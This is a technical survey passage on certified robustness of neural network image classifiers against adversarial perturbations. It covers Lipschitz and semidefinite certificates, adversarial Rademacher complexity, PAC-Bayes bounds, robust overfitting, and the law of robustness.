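Certified accuracy on a test set is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack on the same examples is an upper bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both, using AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, for the upper bound. If the bounds are far apart, either the attack is too weak or the certificates are too pessimistic, and the two figures alone are not enough to tell which.

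The capacity theorem is still useful because it needs no held-out data, covers every network in the class before training begins, and relates robust error to quantities that training can change. But the held-out test measures one network's robust error far more precisely.

### Certificates from the global slope

The quality of a held-out guarantee depends on the certificates. Deciding whether any perturbation of a given size changes a ReLU network's prediction is NP-complete in general, as Brau and colleagues note, so practical methods certify a radius that may be smaller than the true one.

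The simplest certificate is the radius γ/L. According to *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), it cannot be improved if L is all we know about the network. With two classes, this follows because a linear function of slope L and margin γ reaches zero at exactly this distance.

With more classes, the prediction changes when another class's score reaches that of the predicted class. The smallest change in l2 distance that closes a gap of size M moves each of the two scores by M/2. This changes the vector of scores by M/√2, so the radius is M/(L√2). If L measures changes in both the input and the scores in the l-infinity norm, the vector of scores has to change by only M/2, and the radius is M/(2L).

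One can also bound the slope of the difference between two scores directly. For classes i and k of a two-layer network, this slope is at most ‖a_i − a_k‖‖W‖, where a_i is the vector of output weights for class i. The resulting radius is never smaller than the one the formula with √2 gives using the product of the layers' spectral norms. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) uses this bound in networks of any depth and proves its steps in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs.

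### Certificates from the slope near an input

A global Lipschitz constant reflects the steepest part of the function, wherever that is. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal robust classifier is almost constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. Such a classifier has a large L, but this doesn't make it fragile in the flat regions.

Their certificate uses the gradient near the input x instead. Let G(R) be the largest gradient norm within distance R of x. A perturbation of size s ≤ R reduces the margin by at most G(R)s, so the prediction is safe up to a radius equal to the smaller of R and margin/G(R). One then chooses the R that maximises this radius.

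In a two-layer ReLU network, a small neighbourhood limits which units can switch. Unit j stays on or off throughout the neighbourhood if |w_j·x| is greater than R‖w_j‖. Writing s_j for the slope of the activation function at unit j, the squared length of the gradient is

the sum over all pairs j, k of a_j a_k (w_j·w_k) s_j s_k

Hein and Andriushchenko bound it by using the largest possible slopes in the positive terms and the smallest in the negative ones. Their theorem requires a differentiable activation function, and their experiments used the smoothed ReLU ln(1 + e^(10z))/10. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extends the guarantee to all Lipschitz functions, including ReLU networks.

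The three-unit network from the first section has hidden weights (3, 4), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and output weights 1, −2 and −1. At the input (1, 2) its output is 7. With L = 5, the global radius is 7/5 = 1.4. At distances less than 2 from this input, the first two units stay on and only the third can switch. The gradient is therefore (3, 2) or (4, 2), and its length is at most 4.47. The local radius is 7/4.47, or about 1.57, and the true distance to the decision boundary is about 1.79.

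The improvement was larger on trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units. The global radius uses the product of the layers' norms, and the following table gives the average ratio of the global radius to the local one on test images.

| | No regularisation | Dropout | Weight decay | Cross-Lipschitz penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

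The local radius was larger in every case, by a factor of up to about eight. Hein and Andriushchenko proposed the cross-Lipschitz penalty in the last column, which adds to the training loss the squared gradients of the differences between class scores, measured at the training points. The penalty improved the guaranteed radii on MNIST while keeping test error competitive, but it did not significantly improve them on CIFAR-10.

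### A semidefinite certificate for two-layer networks

For l-infinity perturbations, the relevant slope is the largest sum of absolute gradient entries. Raghunathan and colleagues bound this slope for networks with one hidden layer by treating the search for the largest sum as an optimisation problem.

At any input, the gradient is the sum of s_j a_j w_j, where s_j is 1 if unit j is on and 0 if it is off. The sum of the absolute values of its entries equals the largest value, over signs t_k = ±1, of

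the sum over all j and k of t_k s_j a_j w_jk

where w_jk is the k-th entry of w_j. Letting the switches s_j and the signs t_k vary freely gives an upper bound on the slope. It may be too high, because some combinations of switches never occur. In the three-unit network, the free problem has the value 8, with units 1 and 3 on and unit 2 off, but no input produces this combination, and the true constant is 7. The l1 path norm, at 10, is higher still.

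The free problem is also hard to solve, since it resembles MAXCUT, an NP-hard problem about dividing a graph in two. A relaxation like the one Goemans and Williamson used for MAXCUT makes it easier. Substituting s_j = (1 + u_j)/2 turns the sum into zᵀMz/4, where z lists the number 1, all the t_k and all the u_j, and M is a symmetric matrix built from the products a_j w_jk. Every entry of z lies between −1 and 1, and zᵀMz depends on z only through the matrix zzᵀ. This matrix is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues) and its diagonal entries are at most 1. The relaxation searches over all matrices with these two properties. The maximum over this larger set is at least as large as the original, so the certificate stays valid, and standard software can compute it.

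The result depends on the weights and not on the input, so it needs to be computed only once for each pair of classes. On MNIST with 500 hidden units, each computation took about ten minutes, and all 45 pairs took roughly eight hours. For training, Raghunathan and colleagues used the dual problem, in which every choice of the dual variables gives a valid upper bound. They adjusted the weights and these variables together, so each step needed only a matrix's largest eigenvalue and the corresponding eigenvector.

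Their network misclassified 4.2 per cent of clean test images, with a certificate that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise this error above 35 per cent. If the 10,000 test images played no part in tuning, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95 per cent confidence that the error on new images under such attacks is at most 36.2 per cent.

Kolter and Wong had developed a certificate based on linear programming at about the same time. Raghunathan and colleagues compared the two methods on networks of the same size:

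| Network | Error under attack | Semidefinite bound | Linear-programming bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Trained with the linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each method gave a useful guarantee only for the network trained with it. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture had an error of about 11 per cent under attack, lower than either network in the table, but its semidefinite bound was far higher. A network can therefore be hard to attack without having a useful certificate. Later in 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang's *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* introduced a tighter relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth, which gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without it.

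In the 2018 experiments, Raghunathan and colleagues also tested whether penalising the norms in generalisation bounds makes a network robust. They trained two more networks of the same size, one with a penalty on the Frobenius norm and one with a penalty on the spectral norm, and tuned all settings, including penalty strength, to reduce the error under attack. Under a single attack, both networks still had an error rate above 35 per cent, which is the upper bound on the certified network's error rate under any attack.

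The choice of norm is part of the explanation. A change of 0.1 in each of 784 pixels has an l2 length of 2.8, so the spectral and Frobenius certificates must multiply ε by 28. Penalties on l2 norms also do not directly target the l-infinity slope. The experiment does not show how robust the same networks were to l2 perturbations.

### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods usually build the Lipschitz limit into the network. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do so. A penalty can push each weight matrix towards an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths. A formula can turn unrestricted parameters into weights with spectral norm at most 1. The training algorithm can also keep the weight matrices orthogonal at every step. A penalty enforces the limit only approximately, while the other two methods can enforce it exactly.

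Training also has to enlarge the margins. With two classes, a suitable loss is

max(0, εL − y f(x))

which is zero once the margin reaches the value needed for a certificate at radius ε. Minimising this loss reduces the first term of the robust margin theorem, in the version with L in place of P in the threshold.

The usual design for a two-layer network limits the spectral norms of both layers, but Vardi and colleagues proved that this does not make the capacity term in the generalisation guarantee independent of width. A network with L = 1 can have excellent certificates on its training set while its width makes every uniform bound vacuous. This is not a problem in practice, because certified accuracy is measured on held-out examples.

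Current benchmarks use deeper networks than the 2018 work did. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses a seven-layer convolutional network, with l-infinity radii of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Its method trains a certifiable network to imitate an adversarially trained one. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) takes a similar approach with ReLU networks but omits CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from its comparison of recent progress, because Lipschitz-based methods are "the unquestioned state-of-the-art" there.

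For l2 perturbations, *LipNeXt* (2026) scales Lipschitz-based networks to a billion parameters and reports the best results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet on all of its measures except certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, or 0.42. An earlier method, AOL, does better there, reaching 49.0 per cent with 136 million parameters, and 71.6 per cent on unperturbed images. In an image with 3,072 pixel values, an l2 radius of 0.42 covers l-infinity changes of only about 2/255. Larger LipNeXt models trained with extra generated images had higher accuracy on clean images but lower certified accuracy.

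### The distribution and the perturbation set

The capacity theorem and the held-out test both assume that new inputs, before any attack, come from the same distribution as the sample. If photographs from another camera have smaller margins, neither percentage applies to them. An individual certificate doesn't need this assumption, because it describes the function f around a single input. But the network may be wrong more often on the new photographs.

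Both methods also cover only perturbations specified in advance. An l-infinity certificate at radius 0.1 covers every l2 perturbation of size 0.1, but on MNIST an l2 certificate at radius 0.1 covers all l-infinity perturbations only up to size 0.0036. Rotating a digit by a few degrees keeps its label but may change many pixels by large amounts, which puts the rotated image outside both sets.

The assumption that the label stays constant may also fail at large radii. For the image of a 1 mentioned earlier, the prediction of Hein and Andriushchenko's network with the cross-Lipschitz penalty changed to 8 only after a perturbation of length 2.6. They judged that the perturbed image lay on the border between a 1 and an 8, and that the new prediction was therefore not a mistake.

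## Bounds on the adversarial loss itself

The robust margin theorem of the previous section allows for a drop of εP in the margin of every training example, even if no perturbation can lower the margin that far. In the three-unit network, for example, the l1 path norm is 10, so the theorem allows for a drop of 1 under l-infinity perturbations of size 0.1. But at the input (1, 1), no such perturbation lowers the output by more than 0.5.

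A second route avoids this overcharge by applying the complexity argument to the worst-case loss. Let f_ε(x, y) be the worst margin, meaning the smallest value of y f(x + v) over all perturbations v of size at most ε. The ramp loss never rises as the margin grows, so the worst loss is the ramp loss of the worst margin. If F_ε is the class of all these functions f_ε for f in F, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

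robust test error ≤ robust training ramp loss + 2R(F_ε)/γ + 3 √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The first term now measures how much perturbations actually hurt performance on the training examples. R(F_ε) is the adversarial Rademacher complexity. Yin and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and Justin Khim and Po-Ling Loh did so independently the same year.

### Linear classifiers

For f(x) = w·x and l-infinity perturbations, the attacker moves each coordinate by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. Coordinate k contributes a fall of ε|w_k|, so

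f_ε(x, y) = y w·x − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the length of w is at most W, this sum can be as large as W√d, which happens when all the weights have the same size.

To bound the complexity, write s for the sum of the random signs and u for σ_1 y_1 x_1 + … + σ_n y_n x_n. Then nR(F_ε) is the average of the largest value of

w·u − εs‖w‖₁

The largest value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest values. The first part gives the ordinary complexity, because a random sign times a fixed label is still a random sign. For the second part, the best choice is w = 0 when s is positive, and the value is ε|s|W√d when s is negative. The average of |s| is at most √n, and by symmetry the negative values account for half of it. Hence

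R(F_ε) ≤ R(F) + εW√d/(2√n)

The lower bound uses the same symmetry. Flipping all the signs and replacing w by −w changes the expression to w·u + εs‖w‖₁ without changing the average of its maximum. The average of two maxima is at least the maximum of the average, and averaging this version with the original cancels the ε terms, so R(F_ε) ≥ R(F). Flipping the signs without replacing w gives −w·u + εs‖w‖₁. Averaging that with the second version cancels the data terms instead, which leaves εs‖w‖₁. Therefore

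R(F_ε) ≥ the larger of R(F) and εW√d/(2.83√n)

Yin and colleagues proved both bounds up to a constant. One step in their proof allows weights of the wrong sign and overstates the maximum when s is large and positive, so their argument for the lower bound has a gap, although the result is correct. The proof above and its explicit constants come from *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020), which also covers perturbations in other norms.

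For images with d = 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, ε√d is 2.8. Suppose the images have length 10, W = 1 and n = 50,000. The ordinary complexity is then at most 0.045, and the attack adds at most 0.006, or 14 per cent. The attack can do far more harm by raising the training loss, since it can lower a margin by up to 2.8 and no margin can exceed 10. More data shrinks the complexity term but does not prevent this fall in the margins.

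The added term exceeds WB/√n, the usual bound on the ordinary complexity, only if ε√d is more than twice the length of the inputs, which means their root-mean-square coordinate is smaller than ε/2. So the factor √d matters most when the inputs' length stays fixed as their dimension grows. If pixel values stay on the same scale, the length of an image also grows like √d, so the ratio of the two terms stays the same.

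Yin and colleagues tested the case where image length is fixed as the dimension changes. They merged or split the pixels of MNIST images to make versions with 196 and 3,136 pixels, keeping the length of every image the same, and trained linear classifiers adversarially on 1,000 images. The robust generalisation gap increased with the dimension. But ε was the same for all three versions, including the original, so the attack also became stronger relative to the pixel values.

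The factor √d comes from measuring weights and perturbations in mismatched norms. When weights are limited in the p-norm and perturbations in the r-norm, Awasthi and colleagues replace it with the larger of 1 and d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p). This is 1 for l2 weights and l2 perturbations, and also for l1 weights and l-infinity perturbations. An l1 limit doesn't make any given classifier more robust, though. A weight vector spread evenly over d coordinates has an l1 norm √d times its l2 norm, so a tight l1 limit excludes it.

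Yin and colleagues found that an l1 penalty reduced the robust gap for both linear classifiers and a four-layer ReLU network. They report only the gap, which would also shrink if the penalty raised the robust training error.

### Why the path-norm proof fails under attack

For a single ReLU unit, the worst perturbation is the same as for a linear function, because ReLU never decreases and the attacker only has to push w·x in one direction. Awasthi and colleagues obtain almost the same upper bound as in the linear case. The ordinary complexity term in their bound excludes positive examples with norm at most ε, because the attacker can always make the unit output zero on them.

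With several units, the attacker has to choose one perturbation for all of them. In the three-unit network at (1, 1), unit 1 computes 3x_1 + 4x_2 and has output weight 1, while unit 2 computes x_2 and has output weight −2. The third unit is off. Lowering x_2 reduces the first unit's contribution but increases the second's. With ε = 0.1, the two contributions can separately fall by at most 0.7 and 0.2, a total of 0.9, but the output can fall by at most 0.5, which happens when both coordinates are lowered.

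If the output weight of unit 2 changes from −2 to −5, the best attack raises x_2 instead of lowering it. Unit 1 therefore receives a different input even though its own weights are the same.

The path-norm proof fails for the adversarial loss. It reduces the network to single units and then removes the ReLUs with the contraction lemma. Both steps require the inputs to stay fixed while the weights vary, but under attack the input to each unit depends on the weights of all the others. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the same obstacle for proofs that remove one layer at a time, because the worst perturbation for a network without its last layer is generally not the worst one for the whole network.

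### Surrogate losses

Both groups that introduced the adversarial complexity avoided this problem by bounding a different loss that is easier to analyse and never smaller than the worst-case loss.

Khim and Loh used what they call a tree transform. Awasthi and colleagues describe the surrogate as based on the adversarial loss of a second network, derived from the first by a tree-like decomposition. For two layers, this amounts to letting the attacker choose a separate perturbation for each hidden unit. In the example above, the fall would be 0.9 instead of 0.5.

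Yin and colleagues used the semidefinite certificate of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, which depends only on the weights. The surrogate margin is therefore the ordinary margin minus an amount that is the same for every example, like ε‖w‖₁ in the linear case. This makes the complexity tractable and the method similar to the first route, with a certified slope in place of P.

The attack adds a term 2εb_1b_2/(γ√n) to their bound, where b_1 limits the sum of the absolute values of the hidden weights and b_2 limits the sum of the lengths of the output weight vectors, one for each class. The dimension d does not appear explicitly, but b_1 limits a sum over dm weights. For d = 784 inputs, m = 500 hidden units and the usual initial variance of 2/d, that sum is about 15,800 before training. With b_1 at that value, ε = 0.1 and n = 50,000 examples, the term is about 14b_2/γ.

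A surrogate is at least as large as the worst-case loss, so a bound on its population value also bounds the robust test error. It does not bound the robust generalisation gap, as Xiao and colleagues point out. For example, if the surrogate loss is 1 on both training and test data, while the robust training error is 0 and the robust test error is 0.6, the surrogate has no gap but the robust gap is 0.6. Surrogate values this loose do occur, as in the previous section's comparison of semidefinite and linear-programming certificates.

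Xiao and colleagues also mention a 2021 surrogate by Gao and Wang, based on an attack that takes a single gradient step. This attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the surrogate loss can be lower than the worst-case loss, and a bound on the surrogate does not bound the robust test error.

### Direct bounds for one hidden layer

Awasthi and colleagues were able to bound the adversarial complexity of a network with one hidden layer without a surrogate. For ReLU networks with path norm at most P and l2 perturbations, their theorem gives

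R(F_ε) ≤ (P(B + ε)/√n) × (1 + √(d(m + 1) ln 36))

(A later passage in the paper has ln(9n) in place of ln 36.) The first factor resembles the ordinary path-norm bound, with B + ε as the maximum length of a perturbed input. The second factor is roughly the square root of the number of weights. For d = 784 and m = 500, it is about 1,190, compared with a factor of 2 in the ordinary bound.

When P(B + ε)/γ = 1, the main term 2R(F_ε)/γ falls below 1 only after about 5.6 million examples, whereas the corresponding term in the first route, 4PB/(γ√n), does so after 16. The first route requires margins above εP, but it gives a far stronger guarantee for networks that have them.

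Awasthi and colleagues also looked for a bound without the factor √(dm). They show that if an input's norm is at least ε, some worst perturbation has the full size ε. For l2 perturbations, they derive a formula for it, given which hidden units are on, off or exactly at zero at the perturbed input. The resulting bound replaces √(dm) with two quantities that count how these patterns divide the training examples. Under certain assumptions, one of the two is at most m raised to an exponent of order 1/ε². With ε = 0.1, this exponent is of order 100, so the bound does not help unless the constants are very small or the data produce few patterns.

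### Covering the weights

Xiao and colleagues found an argument that works for networks of any depth. It starts by comparing two networks f and g on one example. Suppose f has the higher worst-case loss, and reaches it at the perturbed input x′. The worst-case loss of g is at least its loss at x′, so the two worst-case losses differ by no more than the ordinary losses of f and g at x′ do. Xiao and colleagues call x′ an intermediate adversarial example. The proof doesn't depend on where x′ is, only on its length being at most B + ε.

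For two networks with weights (a, W) and (a′, W′), the outputs at x′ differ by at most

(B + ε)(‖a‖‖W − W′‖_F + ‖a − a′‖‖W′‖_F)

Networks with similar weights therefore have similar worst-case losses, and a finite grid of weights is enough to approximate the whole class. A ball of radius M in a space of k dimensions needs at most (3M/δ)^k grid points to bring every point within distance δ of one. The hidden layer has k = dm, so the logarithm of the number of grid points is proportional to dm. Dudley's integral, a standard formula, converts this count into a complexity. If ‖a‖ is at most A and ‖W‖_F is at most M, the result for two layers is

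R(F_ε) ≤ 24 AM(B + ε) √((dm + m) ln 6) / √n

For deeper networks, the bound contains the product of the layers' Frobenius norms and the square root of the total number of weights. Earlier covering proofs, such as that of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, avoid the second factor by approximating each layer's outputs on the training set. Xiao and colleagues approximate the weights instead, because the attacked inputs are not a fixed set.

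They describe their two-layer bound as strictly tighter than that of Awasthi and colleagues because it has no factor that grows with ln n. This is true of the rate, but the printed constants make the new bound larger at any realistic sample size. For d = 784 and m = 500, its factor is about 20,000, while the factor in the earlier bound is 1,190, or 2,260 with ln(9n) included at 50,000 examples.

It is unclear how much of this is unavoidable under attack. Xiao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order AM(B + ε)/√n, which does not include the number of weights. Their proof uses a linear network, with the identity as its activation function, but the argument carries over to ReLU. Two ReLU units can compute any linear function with a path norm of twice the length of its weight vector, so networks with path norm P have at least the adversarial complexity of linear functions with W = P/2. For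 l-infinity perturbations, this lower bound includes a term of order εP√(d/n). The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor that grows with the width.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

The PAC-Bayes bounds of Dziugaite and Roy apply to a randomised network. In 2018, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro used the same theory to bound the error of the trained network itself. Suppose that adding random noise to the weights changes no output by more than γ/4, on any allowed input, with probability at least 1/2. Then the test error is at most the share of training margins below γ plus

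4 √((KL + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1))

where KL is the relative entropy between the noisy weights and the prior. Networks with small norms tolerate more noise, which makes KL smaller.

*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Farnia, Zhang and Tse extended this result in 2018 to particular attack methods and smooth activation functions. For a single-step attack, the 2018 bound has an extra factor containing ε/κ, where κ is a lower limit on the length of the loss gradient. This gradient can be very small on an example that the network classifies confidently, which makes the bound very large.

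A 2023 paper by Xiao, Sun and Luo removed this factor. The worst margins of the noisy and the original network differ by no more than the largest change in output within the perturbation ball, so the original argument works if the noise condition covers inputs of length up to B + ε. For two layers of width h, the main term is of order

((B + ε)/γ) ‖a‖ √(‖W‖² + ‖W‖_F²) √(h ln h / n)

This bound differs from the one without attacks only in that B + ε replaces B and the training margins are those of the attacked examples. It depends less strongly on network size than the covering bound does, with the width replacing the number of weights. Jin and colleagues then allow correlated noise in the weights and use the resulting bound to motivate a training penalty on those correlations.

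### The robust gap in practice

A bound on the adversarial complexity limits how far the robust test loss can exceed the robust training loss, but it does not guarantee that training can make the robust training loss small. Xiao and colleagues report an extreme case for VGG-19, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The attacks take repeated gradient steps to increase the loss and change each pixel by at most 8/255.

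| Training and test condition | Training error | Test error | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean images | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 |
| Ordinary training, attacked images | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial training, clean images | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 |
| Adversarial training, attacked images | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 |

The network with no robust gap fails on every attacked image. An adversarially trained network correctly classifies almost every attacked training image but misclassifies more than half of the attacked test images. This failure of robustness to generalise is called robust overfitting.

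The gap between training and test accuracy has narrowed since the ResNet result that Yin and colleagues reported in 2018. Xiao and colleagues cite methods from 2020 and 2021 that reach about 80 per cent in training and 60 per cent in testing. This cuts the gap from 49 points to 20, but only 13 of those 29 points come from better test accuracy, and the other 16 come from lower training accuracy. More recent methods also train on images from generative models, which Jin and colleagues list among the improvements to adversarial training. Robust overfitting remains a problem, though the VGG-19 figures overstate it for the best current methods.

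The factor B + ε in the bounds does not explain the size of the gap on attacked images. For the adversarially trained VGG-19, that gap is 2.2 times the gap on clean images. A CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean norm of at most about 55, and a change of 8/255 in every pixel has a norm of about 1.7, so the factor rises by only 3 per cent for the images with the largest norm.

Xiao and colleagues attribute this difference to the part of the bound that does not depend on training. But their bound for attacked images also contains the network's width, which is missing from the ordinary bound they compare it with, at least partly because the two bounds are proved by different methods. The bounds for the VGG networks also exceed 10⁹, so the theorem does not support the assumption that the gap is proportional to the bound.

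Their measurements of the weights are more informative. Across VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adversarial training produced a larger product of weight norms, relative to the margin, than ordinary training did. This agrees with the gap on clean images, which was 26 points after adversarial training and 10 after ordinary training. Stronger weight decay reduced the norms and improved generalisation but raised the training error, and at a weight decay of 0.01 training failed completely. Xiao and colleagues suggest that networks with small norms cannot fit attacked training examples, and say that testing this would take larger experiments. The law of robustness, discussed in the next section, also concerns what a network can fit.

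### How much more data robustness needs

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a gap. Schmidt and co-authors (2018) studied two classes that follow spherical normal distributions in d dimensions. According to Yin and colleagues' summary of the result, a constant number of examples is enough for low test error, but low robust error under l-infinity attacks requires on the order of √d examples.

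The formula for the linear case shows where √d comes from. Take d = 10,000, and suppose each coordinate of an input is the label y plus normal noise with standard deviation d^(1/4)/2 = 5. Let the weight vector be the average of y_i x_i over the training examples.

With one training example, the margin on new inputs averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, and the test error is about 1 in 20,000. But noise in the example makes most of the weights large, so ‖w‖₁ is about 40,700. An attack with ε = 0.5 lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, or about 20,400, and succeeds on nearly every input. Averaging over more examples reduces this noise. With ten examples, ‖w‖₁ is about 15,100 and the robust error is about 0.4 per cent.

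With d = 10,000, the average worst margin becomes positive at about five examples. With d = 100 million, a single example still gives low test error, but the worst margin becomes positive only at about 480 examples. The number of examples needed for a positive worst margin therefore grew by a factor of about 100, roughly the square root of the 10,000-fold increase in dimension.

VC dimension does not reflect this difference. Yin and colleagues cite a proof by Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal that the VC dimension of linear classifiers does not increase under attack. This is consistent with Schmidt's result because the VC dimension is about d, so a bound based on it requires more than √d examples even without an attack. Schmidt's result concerns one family of distributions, and the number of examples needed for robustness on photographs may grow differently.

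### When the test distribution differs

Deng, Mahdavi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Robustness Transfer*, drop the assumption that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. They consider a source distribution, which supplies the labelled training data, and a target distribution, on which the network has to work. Their bound on the robust target loss adds several terms to the robust source loss:

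- a discrepancy between the distributions, which is the largest difference, over all pairs of networks in the class, between how much the pair disagrees under attack on the source and on the target,
- a term that is small only if the best robust networks for the two distributions have low robust loss and agree with each other,
- the adversarial complexity of pairs of networks, once for each distribution, and the usual confidence terms.

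The bound uses pairs because one can measure their disagreement without target labels. This makes the complexity larger. For two-layer ReLU networks with path norm at most P and l-infinity perturbations, it is at most of order

P²(B² + dε²) √(dm ln n / n)

plus a smaller term. The path norm now enters as a square. With d = 784, m = 500 and n = 50,000, the square root alone is about 9.

For linear classifiers whose weights have bounded l2 or l1 norm, Deng and colleagues prove that the adversarial complexity of pairs is at least as large as the ordinary complexity. They say it is always greater, but the extra term in their lower bound is zero for these norms and negative for p-norms with p above 2.

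Their experiments used five collections of digit images. The table gives the percentage accuracy of adversarially trained networks. MNIST-M is a variant of MNIST, and SynthDigits contains synthetic digits.

| Source and target | Clean, source | Clean, target | Attacked, source | Attacked, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 99.0 | 49.5 | 98.3 | 31.9 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 99.0 | 19.4 | 98.3 | 14.6 |
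| SynthDigits to SVHN | 95.6 | 64.1 | 84.8 | 17.9 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 76.2 | 56.2 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| SVHN to SynthDigits | 76.2 | 78.9 | 42.6 | 60.2 |

Robust accuracy often falls further than clean accuracy, as in the first three rows. Robust accuracy rises in the last two rows because MNIST and SynthDigits are easier than SVHN. The discrepancy in the bound is the same in both directions, so it cannot account for this asymmetry.

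Adversarial training can also improve clean accuracy on the target. It raised clean accuracy on MNIST-M from 34.7 to 49.5 per cent for networks trained on MNIST, but lowered clean accuracy on MNIST from 59.6 to 56.2 per cent for networks trained on SVHN. Deng and colleagues prove a related result for linear classifiers when both distributions share the same labelling rule. The ordinary target error is at most the robust source error plus a remainder that cannot increase as ε grows. But the robust source error increases with ε, so a larger ε improves the guarantee only if training can keep that error low.

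## How many units a smooth fit requires

A class of functions that correlates only weakly with random labels cannot fit them, so a network needs a large path norm to fit noise. The same reasoning, applied to networks with m hidden units and a Lipschitz constant of at most L, gives a lower bound on the number of units a smooth fit requires.

### The conjecture of 2020

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, stated the limit as a conjecture. Draw n inputs at random from the unit sphere in d dimensions and label each +1 or −1 by a coin flip. The conjecture says that, with high probability, every two-layer network with m units that fits these labels exactly has

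L ≥ c √(n/m)

where c is a universal constant. The weights can have any size, and the activation function can be any Lipschitz function.

About n/d units are enough to fit the labels if smoothness doesn't matter, but the conjecture then puts L at order √d or more. Keeping L bounded as n grows would take on the order of n units, or about one per example, which is d times as many. Bubeck and colleagues also conjectured that some activation function allows networks to reach the lower bound on L at every width between n/d and n.

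The wide end of this range is easy to verify. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly perpendicular to one another, so in the network

f(x) = 10y_1 ReLU(x_1·x − 0.9) + … + 10y_n ReLU(x_n·x − 0.9)

each unit responds only in a small cap around its own training input. The caps do not overlap, and the network fits every label with L at most 10. At the narrow end, Bubeck and colleagues found an approximate fit with L of order √d, using powers as activation functions and assuming that n is close to an even power of d. For widths in between, they assign n/m inputs with the same label to each ReLU unit. This gives L of order n/m, times a factor of log d, instead of √(n/m).

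In another experiment, ReLU networks with m units were trained to fit random labels on n examples, and the largest gradient norm at 1,000 random points was recorded. With up to 2,000 examples, this norm grew roughly linearly with √(n/m). With 10,000 examples and input dimension d between 10 and 5,000, it stayed roughly constant for networks with n units and grew linearly with √d for networks with 10n/d units. These results support the conjecture only indirectly, because the function may be steeper at points that weren't sampled and training may not find the smoothest fit.

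The path-norm bound proves a weaker version. As shown earlier, fitting random labels on inputs of length 1 takes a path norm of at least about √n/2. The path norm is at most √m‖a‖‖W‖, so

‖a‖‖W‖ ≥ √(n/m)/2

Bubeck and colleagues give this argument for networks without biases, with a constant of 1 instead of 1/2. But L may be much smaller than ‖a‖‖W‖.

They proved a lower bound on L itself, of order √(d/m), for n ≥ d. The output of a network with m units depends only on the projection of the input onto the span of its m weight vectors. Two random inputs are about √2 apart, but their projections are typically about √(2m/d) apart. If the inputs have opposite labels, the output has to change by 2 over this shorter distance, so L is at least about √(2d/m). The weight vectors depend on the data, so the proof averages over many pairs of inputs. The bound matches the conjecture when n is close to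 d, but it is not useful once m exceeds d.

### Where √(n/m) comes from

A smooth function on a high-dimensional sphere is almost constant over most of the sphere. If its Lipschitz constant is L and the dimension is d, its value at a random point is usually within about L/√d of its average. This property is called concentration of measure, or isoperimetry.

Fix one such function f before drawing the labels, and consider its correlation with them,

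(y_1 f(x_1) + … + y_n f(x_n))/n

The average value of f contributes very little, because the labels nearly cancel. Deviations from the average contribute a random amount with standard deviation about L/√(nd).

The best of N functions can exceed this by a factor of about √(2 ln N). As in the covering argument of Xiao and colleagues, rounding the roughly dm weights to a fine grid leaves N networks, with ln N of order dm apart from a logarithmic factor. The largest correlation that any of them reaches is therefore of order

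L/√(nd) × √(dm) = L√(m/n)

An exact fit has a correlation of 1, so L must be at least of order √(n/m). Increasing the dimension makes each function flatter but the class of functions larger, and these two effects cancel in the bound.

For example, take n = 10,000 and d = 100, and ignore constants and logarithms. The smallest networks that can fit the labels have about 100 units. At this width the correlation is at most L/10, so L is at least 10. The training margins are 1, so the guaranteed radius γ/L is at most 0.1. With 10,000 units, the bound only requires L to be at least 1. Any network that fits the labels already meets this requirement, because its output has to change by 2 between inputs that are at most 2 apart.

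The same calculation gives a generalisation bound with complexity of order L√(m/n), which is smaller than the parameter-counting estimate √(dm/n) if L is below √d. The factor √m agrees with the lower bound of Vardi and colleagues, who show that networks can fit about m(‖a‖‖W‖)² labels on suitable inputs in sufficiently high dimension. On those inputs, there is therefore a fit with L of order √(n/m).

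### A derivation from Rademacher complexity

Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, obtained a bound of the same form without counting parameters. Let G be the largest Rademacher complexity of the class on n/2 inputs, relative to the length of the longest input. Their theorem says that every function in the class that fits random labels on the unit sphere, exactly or nearly, has L ≥ 0.007/G. If ‖a‖ is at most A and every hidden weight vector has length at most V, G is of order AV√(m/n) or less, which gives

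L ≥ (c/(AV)) √(n/m)

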